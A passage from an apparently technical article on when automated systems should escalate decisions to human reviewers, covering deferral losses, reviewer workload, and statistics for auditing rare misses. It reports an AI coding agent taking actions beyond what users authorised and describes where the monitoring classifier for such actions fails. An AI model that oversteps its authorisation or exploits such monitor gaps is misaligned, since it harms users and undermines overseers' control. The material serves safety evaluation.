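The first term is the ordinary log loss, which falls as the share for the true answer rises. The second falls as the share for deferring rises, but only on cases where the expert was right. If the expert is right with probability a on cases with the same features, the expected loss is lowest when the share of each answer is its true probability divided by 1 + a and the share for deferring is a/(1 + a). The system therefore defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer.

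Suppose an alert has a 30% chance of being harmful and an analyst would judge it correctly 90% of the time. The shares are 0.37 for "harmless", 0.16 for "harmful" and 0.47 for deferring, so the alert goes to the analyst. If the alert instead has a 1% chance of being harmful and the analyst would be right 98% of the time, the system closes it, because this version of the loss treats all mistakes as equally bad and "harmless" is right 99% of the time. But if a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews, closing the alert costs as much as 10 reviews on average.

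Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general loss for unequal costs. If c(i) is the cost of option i on a training case and c_max is the cost of the worst option, the loss is

L = −Σ (c_max − c(i)) × ln s_i.

For each case, the loss gives the lower-cost option, "act" or "review", a weight equal to the difference in cost, and gives the other option a weight of 0. On a harmless case, acting costs 0 and reviewing costs 1, so "act" gets a weight of 1. On a harmful case that the reviewer would catch, acting costs 1,000 and reviewing costs 1, so "review" gets a weight of 999, the same as in Elkan's formula. On a harmful case that the reviewer would miss, acting still costs 1,000, but reviewing costs 1,001 because the review doesn't prevent the harm, so "act" gets a weight of 1. With enough data, the resulting policy escalates when h > R/(q × C), the rule for reviewers who catch a share q of harm.

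The general loss thus leads to the right decision rule, but for every training case it requires two facts that logs often lack: whether acting alone would cause harm and whether a reviewer would notice.

Missing reviewer answers are sometimes easier to fill in than missing outcomes. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, which counted all mistakes equally, only 5,000 training images had expert answers, taken from real annotators' labels. They trained a model to predict when the expert would be wrong and used its predictions for another 50,000 images. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a method that estimated the classifier's and the expert's confidence separately.

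Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that this is risky because the classifier becomes weakest on the cases it would normally hand over, and it may have to decide those cases itself when reviewers are away.

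### Unequal costs and limited reviewers

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, propose a method called DeCCaF that trains its parts separately. One model, the classifier, estimates the chance that an application to open a bank account is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that a particular analyst would judge it correctly. Both models weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. An optimiser then distributes each batch of cases among the analysts and the classifier, within limits on how many each analyst can take.

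The optimiser assigns the whole batch together because the best choice for one case can leave a worse choice for another. Suppose analyst A is right about the first case 95% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while analyst B is right 90% and 60% of the time. Each has time for one case. Giving the first case to A, its best analyst, leaves the second to B, and they get 1.55 cases right on average. Swapping them raises the average to 1.80.

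DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision per training case, whereas many earlier methods with several experts required a decision from every expert on every case. DeCCaF still needs a label showing whether each application really was fraudulent.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million artificial applications modelled on real ones. In this set, 1.1% of the applications were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and each alert went to a classifier or one of nine simulated analysts. The table compares DeCCaF with assigning alerts at random. Costs are per 100 alerts, and one missed fraud counts as 1.

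| Cost of a missed fraud | Fewer alerts: random | Fewer alerts: DeCCaF | More alerts: random | More alerts: DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 false alarms | 12.2 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.85 |
| 17.5 false alarms | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.19 |
| 88 false alarms | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

DeCCaF reduced the cost by 9% to 19% in five of the six settings. In the sixth, which had fewer alerts and the most expensive misses, it did no better than chance assignment. When misses were that expensive, its model of which analyst would be right had a ranking score below 0.5, worse than guessing, for both numbers of alerts. The simulated analysts may have made too few serious mistakes for the model to learn from. Missed frauds were about 0.3% of their decisions in these settings, or roughly 80 in 26,000, which is about nine per analyst.

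The tests therefore suggest that estimating individual reviewers' accuracy gets harder just as it becomes more valuable. They don't show whether DeCCaF would escalate the right number of cases, because the classifier and the analysts each had to take about a tenth of the alerts. The tests also excluded frauds that the alert model had not flagged.

### When the best choice is rarely the expert

If a person is the right choice for only a few cases in a thousand, a deferral system can get a low average loss by never choosing the person. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with MILD, a method for training a router, which is a model that decides which of several fixed experts should handle each case.

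Let f_k be the router's score for expert k, and let r_k be a reward that is larger when expert k is cheap and accurate compared with the others. The loss on a case is

L = Σ_k r_k × ln Σ_j exp[(f_j − f_k)/ρ_k].

The new element, ρ_k, is roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of cases where expert k is the best choice. Dividing by a small ρ_k increases the penalty for ranking a rarely needed expert too low. If one expert is best on 95% of cases and another on 5%, the same score gap counts about 2.7 times as much when the second expert is underrated.

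The experts in the tests were image classifiers and language models. In the most realistic test, a router chose among three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to answer mathematics and history questions. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, and 1.0, 0.6 or 0.1 for using the largest, middle or smallest model. The largest model was the best choice for 31.2% of questions. An earlier deferral method sent every question to the smallest model. MILD sent 17.9% of questions to the largest and reduced the average loss from 0.928 to 0.813.

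The earlier method failed much like an escalation policy that never escalates. MILD's improvement is encouraging, but the test is very different from human review. It penalized using the largest model as much as a wrong answer, so failing to choose that model was never disastrous. In a more extreme test, where the largest model was best for 95% of questions, the rare right choice was a smaller model. Missing that choice mainly wastes computing time, whereas a missed escalation can do serious damage.

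MILD also needs data on how every expert would do on each training question. This was easy to collect for three small language models and 4,000 questions. With human reviewers, it would take 4,000 reviews, and about eight of those would be costly cases at the base rate in the running example.

### Language models that calculate the expected cost

A language model can also decide whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films, and used a set of ethical dilemmas as an extra check. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. Most prompts included an accuracy figure, such as the share of applicants with a certain credit score whose loans had been approved.

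DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this accuracy figure and fitted a line to each model's escalation rate. They call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. Since the best threshold is 1 − R/C, each implicit threshold would be the best one at a particular cost ratio.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
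| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half even when the prediction is certain to be right. The prompts in this part of the study gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a miss that costs as much as 1,000 reviews requires a threshold of 99.9%, and no model was close to that by default. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. An organisation that swaps one model for another could therefore change its escalation policy without noticing.

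Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, then measured how often the model made the lower-cost choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

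Even the best combination made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight. Fine-tuning on written calculations did much better. In the training examples, the calculation subtracted the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and checked whether the result was above 1. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice essentially every time, both at six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film data, which the training had left out.

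However, the model had learned to do the arithmetic but not to estimate its own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the share of lower-cost choices fell to about 84%. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then calculated correctly with it. At high cost ratios the made-up figure rarely matters, because the model should escalate at any accuracy in that range. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

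In the running example, an invented accuracy of 80% would lead the model to escalate all 100,000 cases. A figure supplied in the prompt would do better only if it were very precise. If accuracy were rounded to whole percentages, "100%" could mean an error rate of up to 0.5%, five times the cost threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's near-perfect result is evidence that a model can apply a cost rule when it is given the probability, but they did not test rare harms or cost ratios above 50.

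Developers can also train a model to respond to costs without writing out the calculation. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to handle ambiguous questions by guessing, answering several versions or asking what the user meant. The prompt contains two prices, α for each clarifying question and β for each word of the final answer. The reward is

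accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If a question has two equally likely meanings and the assistant knows both answers, guessing earns 50 points on average and asking can earn 100. Asking is then better whenever α is below 50, ignoring the length of the answer.

A second model played the user. For each question and pair of penalties, Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward. They trained the assistant on good examples of that sequence, then repeated the process with the improved assistant. Averaging matters because a lucky guess can earn more than a sensible question in a single conversation. The trained assistant adjusted its behaviour to the penalties, including values not seen in training. Models that only had the penalties in their prompts did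 not, even when they reasoned step by step.

An escalation policy trained this way could respond to a new review price or miss cost without retraining. But the costly event must occur often enough in the simulated training conversations to affect the average reward. Berant and colleagues used 192 conversations for each meaning of a question. If harm occurs in 0.2% of runs, there is a 68% chance that 192 runs contain none, and never asking would then earn the highest average reward. Developers would have to make harm more common in the simulation and then correct for its true frequency.

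### Asking people during training

A system can also ask people for help while it learns. DAgger does this for every state the system reaches. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, try to limit the questions to moments when a person would want to take over. "Robot-gated" means the machine decides when to ask, so nobody has to watch it all the time.

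The AIM method starts with a few runs in which a person watches and intervenes. It then trains a function Q to estimate how much an action needs intervention. The target is −1 for the action the person took and +1 for the agent's own action if it differs from the person's by more than a set amount. The agent asks for help when Q is above a cut-off. Another term in the loss passes high values back to earlier states, so the agent can ask before it makes a mistake. As the agent's actions become more like the person's, fewer of them get a target of +1 and the agent asks less often.

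Earlier methods requested human help when the agent was uncertain. In a driving simulator, Cai and colleagues found that the uncertainty measure gave no warning when the car in front turned suddenly, but triggered a request for help on a bend the agent could already handle. AIM improved on Thrifty-DAgger, an uncertainty-based method, by 40% in both the amount of human control needed and the speed of learning.

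AIM learns from disagreements, not from their consequences. A large but harmless difference in steering gets a target of +1, while a small one that causes a crash may get none. Developers could give more weight to disagreements with serious consequences, but they would need to know what the consequences are. Like DAgger, AIM needs a test environment and a person who recognises danger.

### Disputed costs, tiny probabilities and overloaded reviewers

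People may never agree on the cost of a miss, especially one that involves injury or lost privacy, but they can often choose a policy without agreeing. In the two-group example, escalating only the higher-risk group is the best policy for any miss cost between about 111 and 4,000 reviews, so a finance team that puts the cost at 200 reviews and a safety team that puts it at 3,000 should choose the same policy.

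If the range is wide enough to change the answer, the organisation can compare the most that each choice could waste. Suppose the estimates run from 1,000 to 8,000 reviews. Acting alone on the lower-risk group then costs the equivalent of 20,000 to 160,000 reviews, while reviewing it costs 80,000. Acting alone could waste up to 80,000 and reviewing up to 60,000, so reviewing is the more cautious choice.

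An organisation can also derive a cost ratio from a target it already accepts. Alves and colleagues had no cost figures for their fraud data, so they derived a ratio of 17.5 from the usual goal for that dataset, which is to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants. An organisation that doesn't name a cost still makes the judgement implicitly. If it lets a system act alone on cases with a 1% chance of harm, it is treating a miss as no worse than 100 reviews.

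A more serious objection is that models estimate probabilities near zero badly when they have few harmful examples, and no choice of cost ratio can correct this. When people already know an action could be disastrous, the best safeguard is a fixed rule that always escalates it. Such actions include deleting backups, changing who has access to a system, and paying a new recipient more than a set amount.

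Such a rule needs no probability estimate and can add few reviews. If it covers 500 of every 100,000 cases, it requires 500 reviews. It saves as much as those reviews cost if it prevents one ordinary miss in every 200,000 cases, or one loss equal to the cost of 100,000 reviews in every 20 million. It also makes the model's task easier. If the worst remaining miss costs as much as 50 reviews, the threshold for the other cases rises from 0.1% to 2%, and an organisation can check a model's estimates at 2% with far less data.

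Fixed rules cover only the dangers someone has thought of. An agent might also delete a backup through a script that a rule does not recognise, so rules should apply to what an action does, not the name of the command. Every new rule also adds to the reviewers' work, and very low thresholds can already send them more cases than they can examine properly.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harm when they receive 20,000 cases but only 40% when they receive all 100,000. In the two-group example, escalating only the higher-risk group leaves 38 misses and costs 58,000. Escalating everything looks more cautious, but it leaves 120 misses, more than three times as many, and costs 220,000. These catch rates are invented, but the testers of Claude Code also refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

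The number of reviews therefore needs a limit that matches the reviewers' working day. DeCCaF sets this limit separately for each batch, because spare time next week doesn't help with today's alerts. Alves and colleagues also warn that sending the hardest cases to the best analyst makes that analyst's record look worse. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly assigned cases, which allows fair comparisons and provides new data on each analyst's accuracy.

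The system also has to adjust when the number of available reviewers changes. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, leave the original model unchanged and train a separate score that compares how well the model and the expert are likely to do on a case. The system defers when the score falls below a cut-off, and in their tests it still performed well when they changed the share of deferred cases without retraining. An organisation could lower the cut-off when half its reviewers are away. Severe categories should stay at the front of the queue, and an action that can't be undone should wait until someone is free to review it.

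## How can misses that almost never occur be measured?

In the running example, policy B escalates 10,000 of 100,000 cases and misses 20 of the 200 costly ones. Those 20 are among the 90,000 cases that nobody reviews, so the organisation can't count them directly.

Accuracy is as misleading here as agreement with people. Policy B is 90.2% accurate, while a system that never escalates is 99.8% accurate.

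The area under the ROC curve, the ranking score quoted in several earlier studies, is the chance that a random costly case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages over every possible number of reviews, including numbers that no organisation would choose. Suppose one model ranks 190 of the 200 costly cases above all the harmless ones and the other 10 at the bottom. A second model ranks all 200 above 95% of the harmless cases and below the remaining 5%. Both score 0.95. With 2,000 reviews, the first model misses 10 costly cases and the second misses all 200. With 10,000, the first still misses 10 and the second misses none.

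### Measures that make misses visible

The most direct measure is the cost per case, which is the total cost of reviews and misses divided by the number of cases. People often disagree about the cost of a miss, so it helps to calculate this for several ratios of miss cost to review cost. The table gives the cost per case as a multiple of the cost of one review.

| Policy | Miss costs 10 reviews | 100 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 10,000 reviews |
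|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| Policy A | 0.03 | 0.17 | 1.61 | 16.0 |
| The human record | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 8.0 |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| Always escalate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Never escalating is cheapest if a miss costs less than about 17 reviews. The human record is cheapest if a miss costs between about 17 and 133 reviews, policy B between about 133 and 4,500, and reviewing everything above 4,500. Policy A is never the cheapest, so the organisation can reject it without agreeing on what a miss costs.

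If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, the miss rate at that number is more useful. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested language-model agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a recorded attack scenario. Five existing methods escalated between 8.5% and 14.0% of the alerts and missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The paper's method, AIDA, has one agent challenge a proposed verdict before another makes the decision. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts but escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Part of its advantage comes from those extra reviews, because attack alerts made up 18% of the total, and a system that escalated 14% would have missed at least 22% of them even if every escalation was correct.

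A risk–coverage curve plots the rate of harm among the cases a system decides alone against their share of all cases. For policy B, these are 0.022% and 90%. Suppose the organisation raises the cut-off, so that the system decides another 8,000 cases alone and misses 80 costly cases instead of 20. The rate of harm rises to 0.082%, which is still below the cost threshold of 0.1%. But among the 8,000 added cases the rate is 0.75%, and deciding them alone saves 8,000 reviews while causing harm that costs as much as 60,000 reviews. An organisation should therefore check the curve's slope as well as its height.

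All of these measures can count every miss equally, which hides differences in severity. Of the 225 attack alerts in the same test, 223 came from scanning and only 2 from an attacker gaining higher privileges. A system that missed only those 2 would have a miss rate of 0.9%. Severity weighting divides the total severity of the missed cases by that of all costly cases. If a privilege alert counts 100 times as much as a scan, missing seven scans gives a weighted miss rate of 1.7%. Missing five scans and both privilege alerts gives 48%, although the plain miss rate is 3.1% in both cases.

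### What an audit that finds nothing can show

Each of these measures requires the number of misses, and the simplest way to estimate it is to review a random sample of the cases the system decided alone. If the organisation audits 1,000 of policy B's 90,000 unreviewed cases, the chance of finding none of the 20 misses is about

(1 − 1,000/90,000)²⁰ = 80%.

The rule of three gives an upper limit for the miss rate when a sample contains no misses. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is over 30. For 1,000 cases without a miss, the limit is 0.3%, or 270 misses among the 90,000, which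 is more than the total number of costly cases in the example.

The audit finds exactly one miss about 18% of the time, which scales up to an estimate of 90. An audit of this size can't produce an estimate close to 20.

To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to the cost threshold of 0.1%, the organisation needs to audit 3,000 cases and find no misses. The audit costs no more than three misses would, but if the pool it samples from contains 20 misses, it will find none only about half the time. If it finds one, the organisation needs to audit about 4,700 cases in total to reach the same limit.

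Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the organisation wants to know whether policy B misses 20 cases or 40. A clean audit of 1,000 has an 80% chance of occurring in the first case and 64% in the second, so it barely favours either. To favour the lower rate by a factor of 1/τ, Kaur's formula requires about

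n = −ln τ / [p × (1 − r)]

clean cases, where p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate divided by the higher one. For odds of ten to one, that is about 10,400 cases. The number grows as harm becomes rarer, so a clean result from a test of fixed size says least about the rarest harms.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate for calculating costs. With 270 misses, acting alone on the 90,000 cases would cost 270,000 and reviewing them would cost 90,000, so the organisation would review everything. But the actual 20 misses cost only 20,000, less than the review. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this and advises using all the available information about the likely rate. Starting assumptions (priors) meant to be neutral also give estimates that are too high here. After a clean audit of 1,000, the commonly used uniform prior gives an average estimate of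 90 misses, and the Jeffreys prior gives 45.

A published rate of "0%" is hard to interpret without the number of cases. If it was rounded to a whole percentage, it could mean 0.4%, or 400 misses in 100,000 cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results published by AI developers and found one based on repeated attempts at a single task. The rule of three requires independent cases, so even a thousand attempts at one task wouldn't let us apply it to the whole range of tasks.

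Auditors can also miss harm. If they recognise only a share q of it, a clean audit of n cases puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 3/(q × n) instead of 3/n. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, three analysts judged the same 2,000 alerts without seeing the original verdicts. They caught 99.9%, 25.1% and 4.8% of the threats. If the analyst who caught 4.8% audited 1,000 cases and found no misses, the miss rate could still be up to about 6%.

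### Auditing the riskier cases more often

An audit finds more misses if it concentrates on the cases with the highest risk scores. The organisation divides the unreviewed cases into groups by score, samples each group at its own rate and estimates the total as

misses = Σ Nⱼ × (kⱼ/nⱼ),

where group j has Nⱼ cases, of which auditors review nⱼ and find kⱼ misses. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses an estimator of this form to measure the accuracy of language models, with groups based on the models' stated confidence. The sampling within each group must be random. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026) describes a design that fixes each group's sampling probability before the audit begins, so that the audit's own results can't influence which cases it includes.

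Suppose the 9,000 unreviewed cases closest to policy B's cut-off contain 16 of the 20 misses, and the other 81,000 contain 4. The table compares three ways to audit 1,000 cases. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses.

| Audited near the cut-off | Audited elsewhere | Chance of finding a miss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (simple random sample) | About 900 | 20% | 42 |
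| 400 | 600 | 53% | 30 |
| 900 | 100 | 82% | 58 |

The method in the last row is the best for finding misses but the worst for counting them, because each audited case in the larger group represents 810 others, so a single miss found there adds 810 to the estimate. The method in the middle row is better for counting, but its typical error of 30 is still larger than the true number of misses.

This approach fails on harms that the score ranks low. Suppose attackers find a method that the model scores as safe, which adds 40 misses to the 81,000 low-scoring cases. The audit in the last row has a 5% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 26% for the middle row and 36% for the simple random sample. Every group therefore needs a reasonable share of the audit, even if its scores are low.

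The organisation can also group cases by kind and sample from each group, as Sophos does when it samples each category of alert equally. If 2% of cases involve backups, a random audit of 1,000 cases will include only about 20 of them, and finding no misses among those 20 is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 14%. *ProxyGuard* (2026) studies the same problem for rare groups in released data and notes that auditing 500 records from a 2% group may require screening 25,000. Screening is quick if a field in the log identifies the group, but not if a person has to read each record.

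### Real, seeded and synthetic test cases

Another way to measure misses is to test the system on cases already known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this in 2026 for the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of a system. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees.

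Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The synthetic result is more precise, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%, but it applies only to the kind of data theft Anthropic generated.

In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the classifier failed for a different reason. It recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Another 1,000 synthetic thefts would not measure this weakness. Synthetic cases can show whether a system handles a known danger and whether a new version handles it better than the last, but not how often that danger occurs in practice or how the system handles dangers nobody thought to generate.

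The 52 real cases have a selection problem too. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often.

The expected number of misses depends on the base rate of dangerous actions as well as the miss rate among them. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a 17% miss rate means 17 misses per million actions. If one in 500 is dangerous, it means 340 per million.

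The base rate also affects which version of the classifier is best. A fast first filter missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding a second stage that reconsiders everything the first one flags reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At a base rate of 0.2%, the second stage avoids about 810 false alarms per 10,000 calls and adds about two misses. The second stage is therefore worth having only if a miss is less than about 390 times as bad as a false alarm. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually makes the agent try another way, so it is less of a burden than a human review.

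Seeding puts known dangerous cases into ordinary work, as Anthropic later did with its testers. This makes the setting more realistic, but someone still has to choose which dangerous cases to include.

Evidence from language models suggests that tests predict behaviour better when their settings are realistic. OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from a model it plans to release, and counts how often the new replies show unwanted behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5.4 behaviours whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method is hardest to apply to agents that use tools, because their behaviour depends on files and services that the test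 has to recreate.

A deliberate search for failures can provide more evidence per attempt than random cases. Kaur describes an attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts that produce no harm, in a test of whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system provides no evidence. But developers rarely know these two success rates.

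### A limit on needless escalations is not a limit on misses

The alert study with the three analysts also shows how a system can pass a strict test and still miss most threats. The study trained its models on 559,792 security events from a telecommunications company and tested them on 74,909 alerts from the following 90 days. Analysts had labelled about half of these alerts as threats. Each method had to keep the benign-escalation fraction, the share of escalated alerts that are harmless, at or below 10%.

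An isolation forest gives high scores to alerts that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. Of the 10,487 alerts it escalated, only 4.1% were harmless, well within the limit. But it caught only about a quarter of the threats (25.7% as reported, or 27% calculated from the precision) and missed more than 27,000.

The limit can't detect this because its formula is

needless escalations / (needless escalations + correct escalations),

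which does not include missed escalations. A system that escalates one obvious attack and ignores everything else gets a perfect score. When the isolation forest escalated only its top 50 alerts, none were harmless, and it caught 0.1% of the threats.

The study compared three methods, and all of them met the limit when they escalated their 32 highest-ranked groups of identical alerts. But they chose almost entirely different groups, and two of the methods had none in common. Each method therefore met the limit while leaving out most of the threats that the others found.

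When costly cases are rare, such a limit can also rule out the best policies. Policy B would fail it because 98.2% of its escalations are needless. A 10% limit makes sense for protecting overloaded analysts, but the organisation should report the miss rate next to it.

Results from one organisation may also not apply to another. The study applied two of its models, without retraining, to 237,783 alerts from a government health agency. The isolation forest's ranking score fell from 0.713 to 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Only 61% of the alerts it selected were threats, compared with 66% of all the agency's alerts. The agency's software recorded some features differently, so the researchers had to substitute others. The company's results were stable over three 30-day periods and didn't indicate that performance would drop at the agency.

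### Setting a cut-off with conformal risk control

Instead of measuring the miss rate of a finished policy, an organisation can choose the cut-off so that the average loss stays below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that makes no assumption about how good the model is. It needs a calibration set of n cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. Let λ be the level of caution, so that a higher λ means more escalations, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i, which is never more than B. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

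[L₁(λ) + ... + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added B allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. The average loss on that case is then at most α if the cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The next case is therefore no more likely to be bad than any calibration case.

Suppose the organisation calibrates on 200 costly cases, counts a miss as a loss of 1 and wants to miss at most 10%. The formula allows 19 misses, because (19 + 1)/201 is just under 10%. Policy B misses 20, so it needs a slightly lower cut-off. A target of 1% requires at least 99 costly cases with no misses among them. With fewer cases, the method escalates everything.

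*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average, over both possible calibration sets and new cases. An organisation usually calibrates once, so its true miss rate may be above the target. If it calibrates on 200 costly cases with a 10% target, the true miss rate will exceed 12% about one time in six.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. If the calibration set contains only the 120 costly cases that people caught, the guarantee covers only harms of the kind people catch, not the 80 they missed. New kinds of case also break the assumption, as do attackers who learn what the system lets through. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the calibration cases if only the mix of features has changed and the organisation can estimate the change. For other changes, they prove that the guarantee weakens as the new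 cases become less like the old ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that exchangeability may not hold in practice and extends the method to data that are not exchangeable.

The loss must also never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Misses satisfy this condition, but total cost can rise because every extra escalation requires another review. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the method can produce an average loss close to the maximum.

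Two papers relax this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces it with stability, which roughly means that adding one case hardly changes the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the average loss can exceed the target by an amount proportional to √(log m / n), where m is the number of settings compared and n is the number of labelled cases. With 100 possible cut-offs and 100,000 labelled cases, this is about 0.7% of the largest loss, ignoring constants. If the largest loss is equivalent to 1,000 reviews, the excess is about 7 reviews per case, whereas reviewing everything takes only 1 review per case.

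### Extrapolating from near misses

If a system's behaviour is partly random, it can behave safely in a test and still have a measurable chance of failing on the same input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that a test is too small to show. For each query, they estimate the probability p that a language model's reply shows some dangerous behaviour, for example by sampling many replies. They then convert p to a score,

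ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts this straight line for a broad class of distributions.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 score at least −1.5 (a failure probability of 1.1%) and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 score at least −1.0 (6.6%). Each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.5, so extending the line gives scores of at least −0.5 (19%) for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and at least 0 (37%) for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. Even if the test produced no failures, the forecast is that some queries will fail often once the model is in wide use.

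Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. A tenfold error is large for an escalation policy, which could miss 200 cases when the forecast was 20.

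The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test and that the straight line continues. Either assumption can fail without any sign in the data. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a much more dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none, and the line will not reflect it. The ten highest scores also vary from one test to the next. The method doesn't directly suit a fixed classifier with a fixed cut-off, because such a system makes the same decision every time it sees the same case and so has no failure probability between 0 and 1 to extrapolate from.

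### Estimating rare failures and tail losses

Simulation can make rare failures more common and then correct for the change, a method called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a language model that gives harmful replies more often, then weights those replies by how likely the original model would be to give them. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method can fail if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original model does produce, because the samples will probably miss it.

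In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They test a set of prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. They then multiply the share of prompts kept at each stage by the share of the last set that crosses the danger threshold. If three stages each keep the worst 10% and 20% of the last set crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.02%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of very long or repetitive replies, which waste computing power.

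However, Eshra and colleagues used sequences of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution as prompts, and they say the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often failures occur in real use. An escalation system would need a simulator that generates realistic cases in realistic proportions. If attacks are ten times as common in the simulator as in practice, the estimated number of misses will be about ten times too high.

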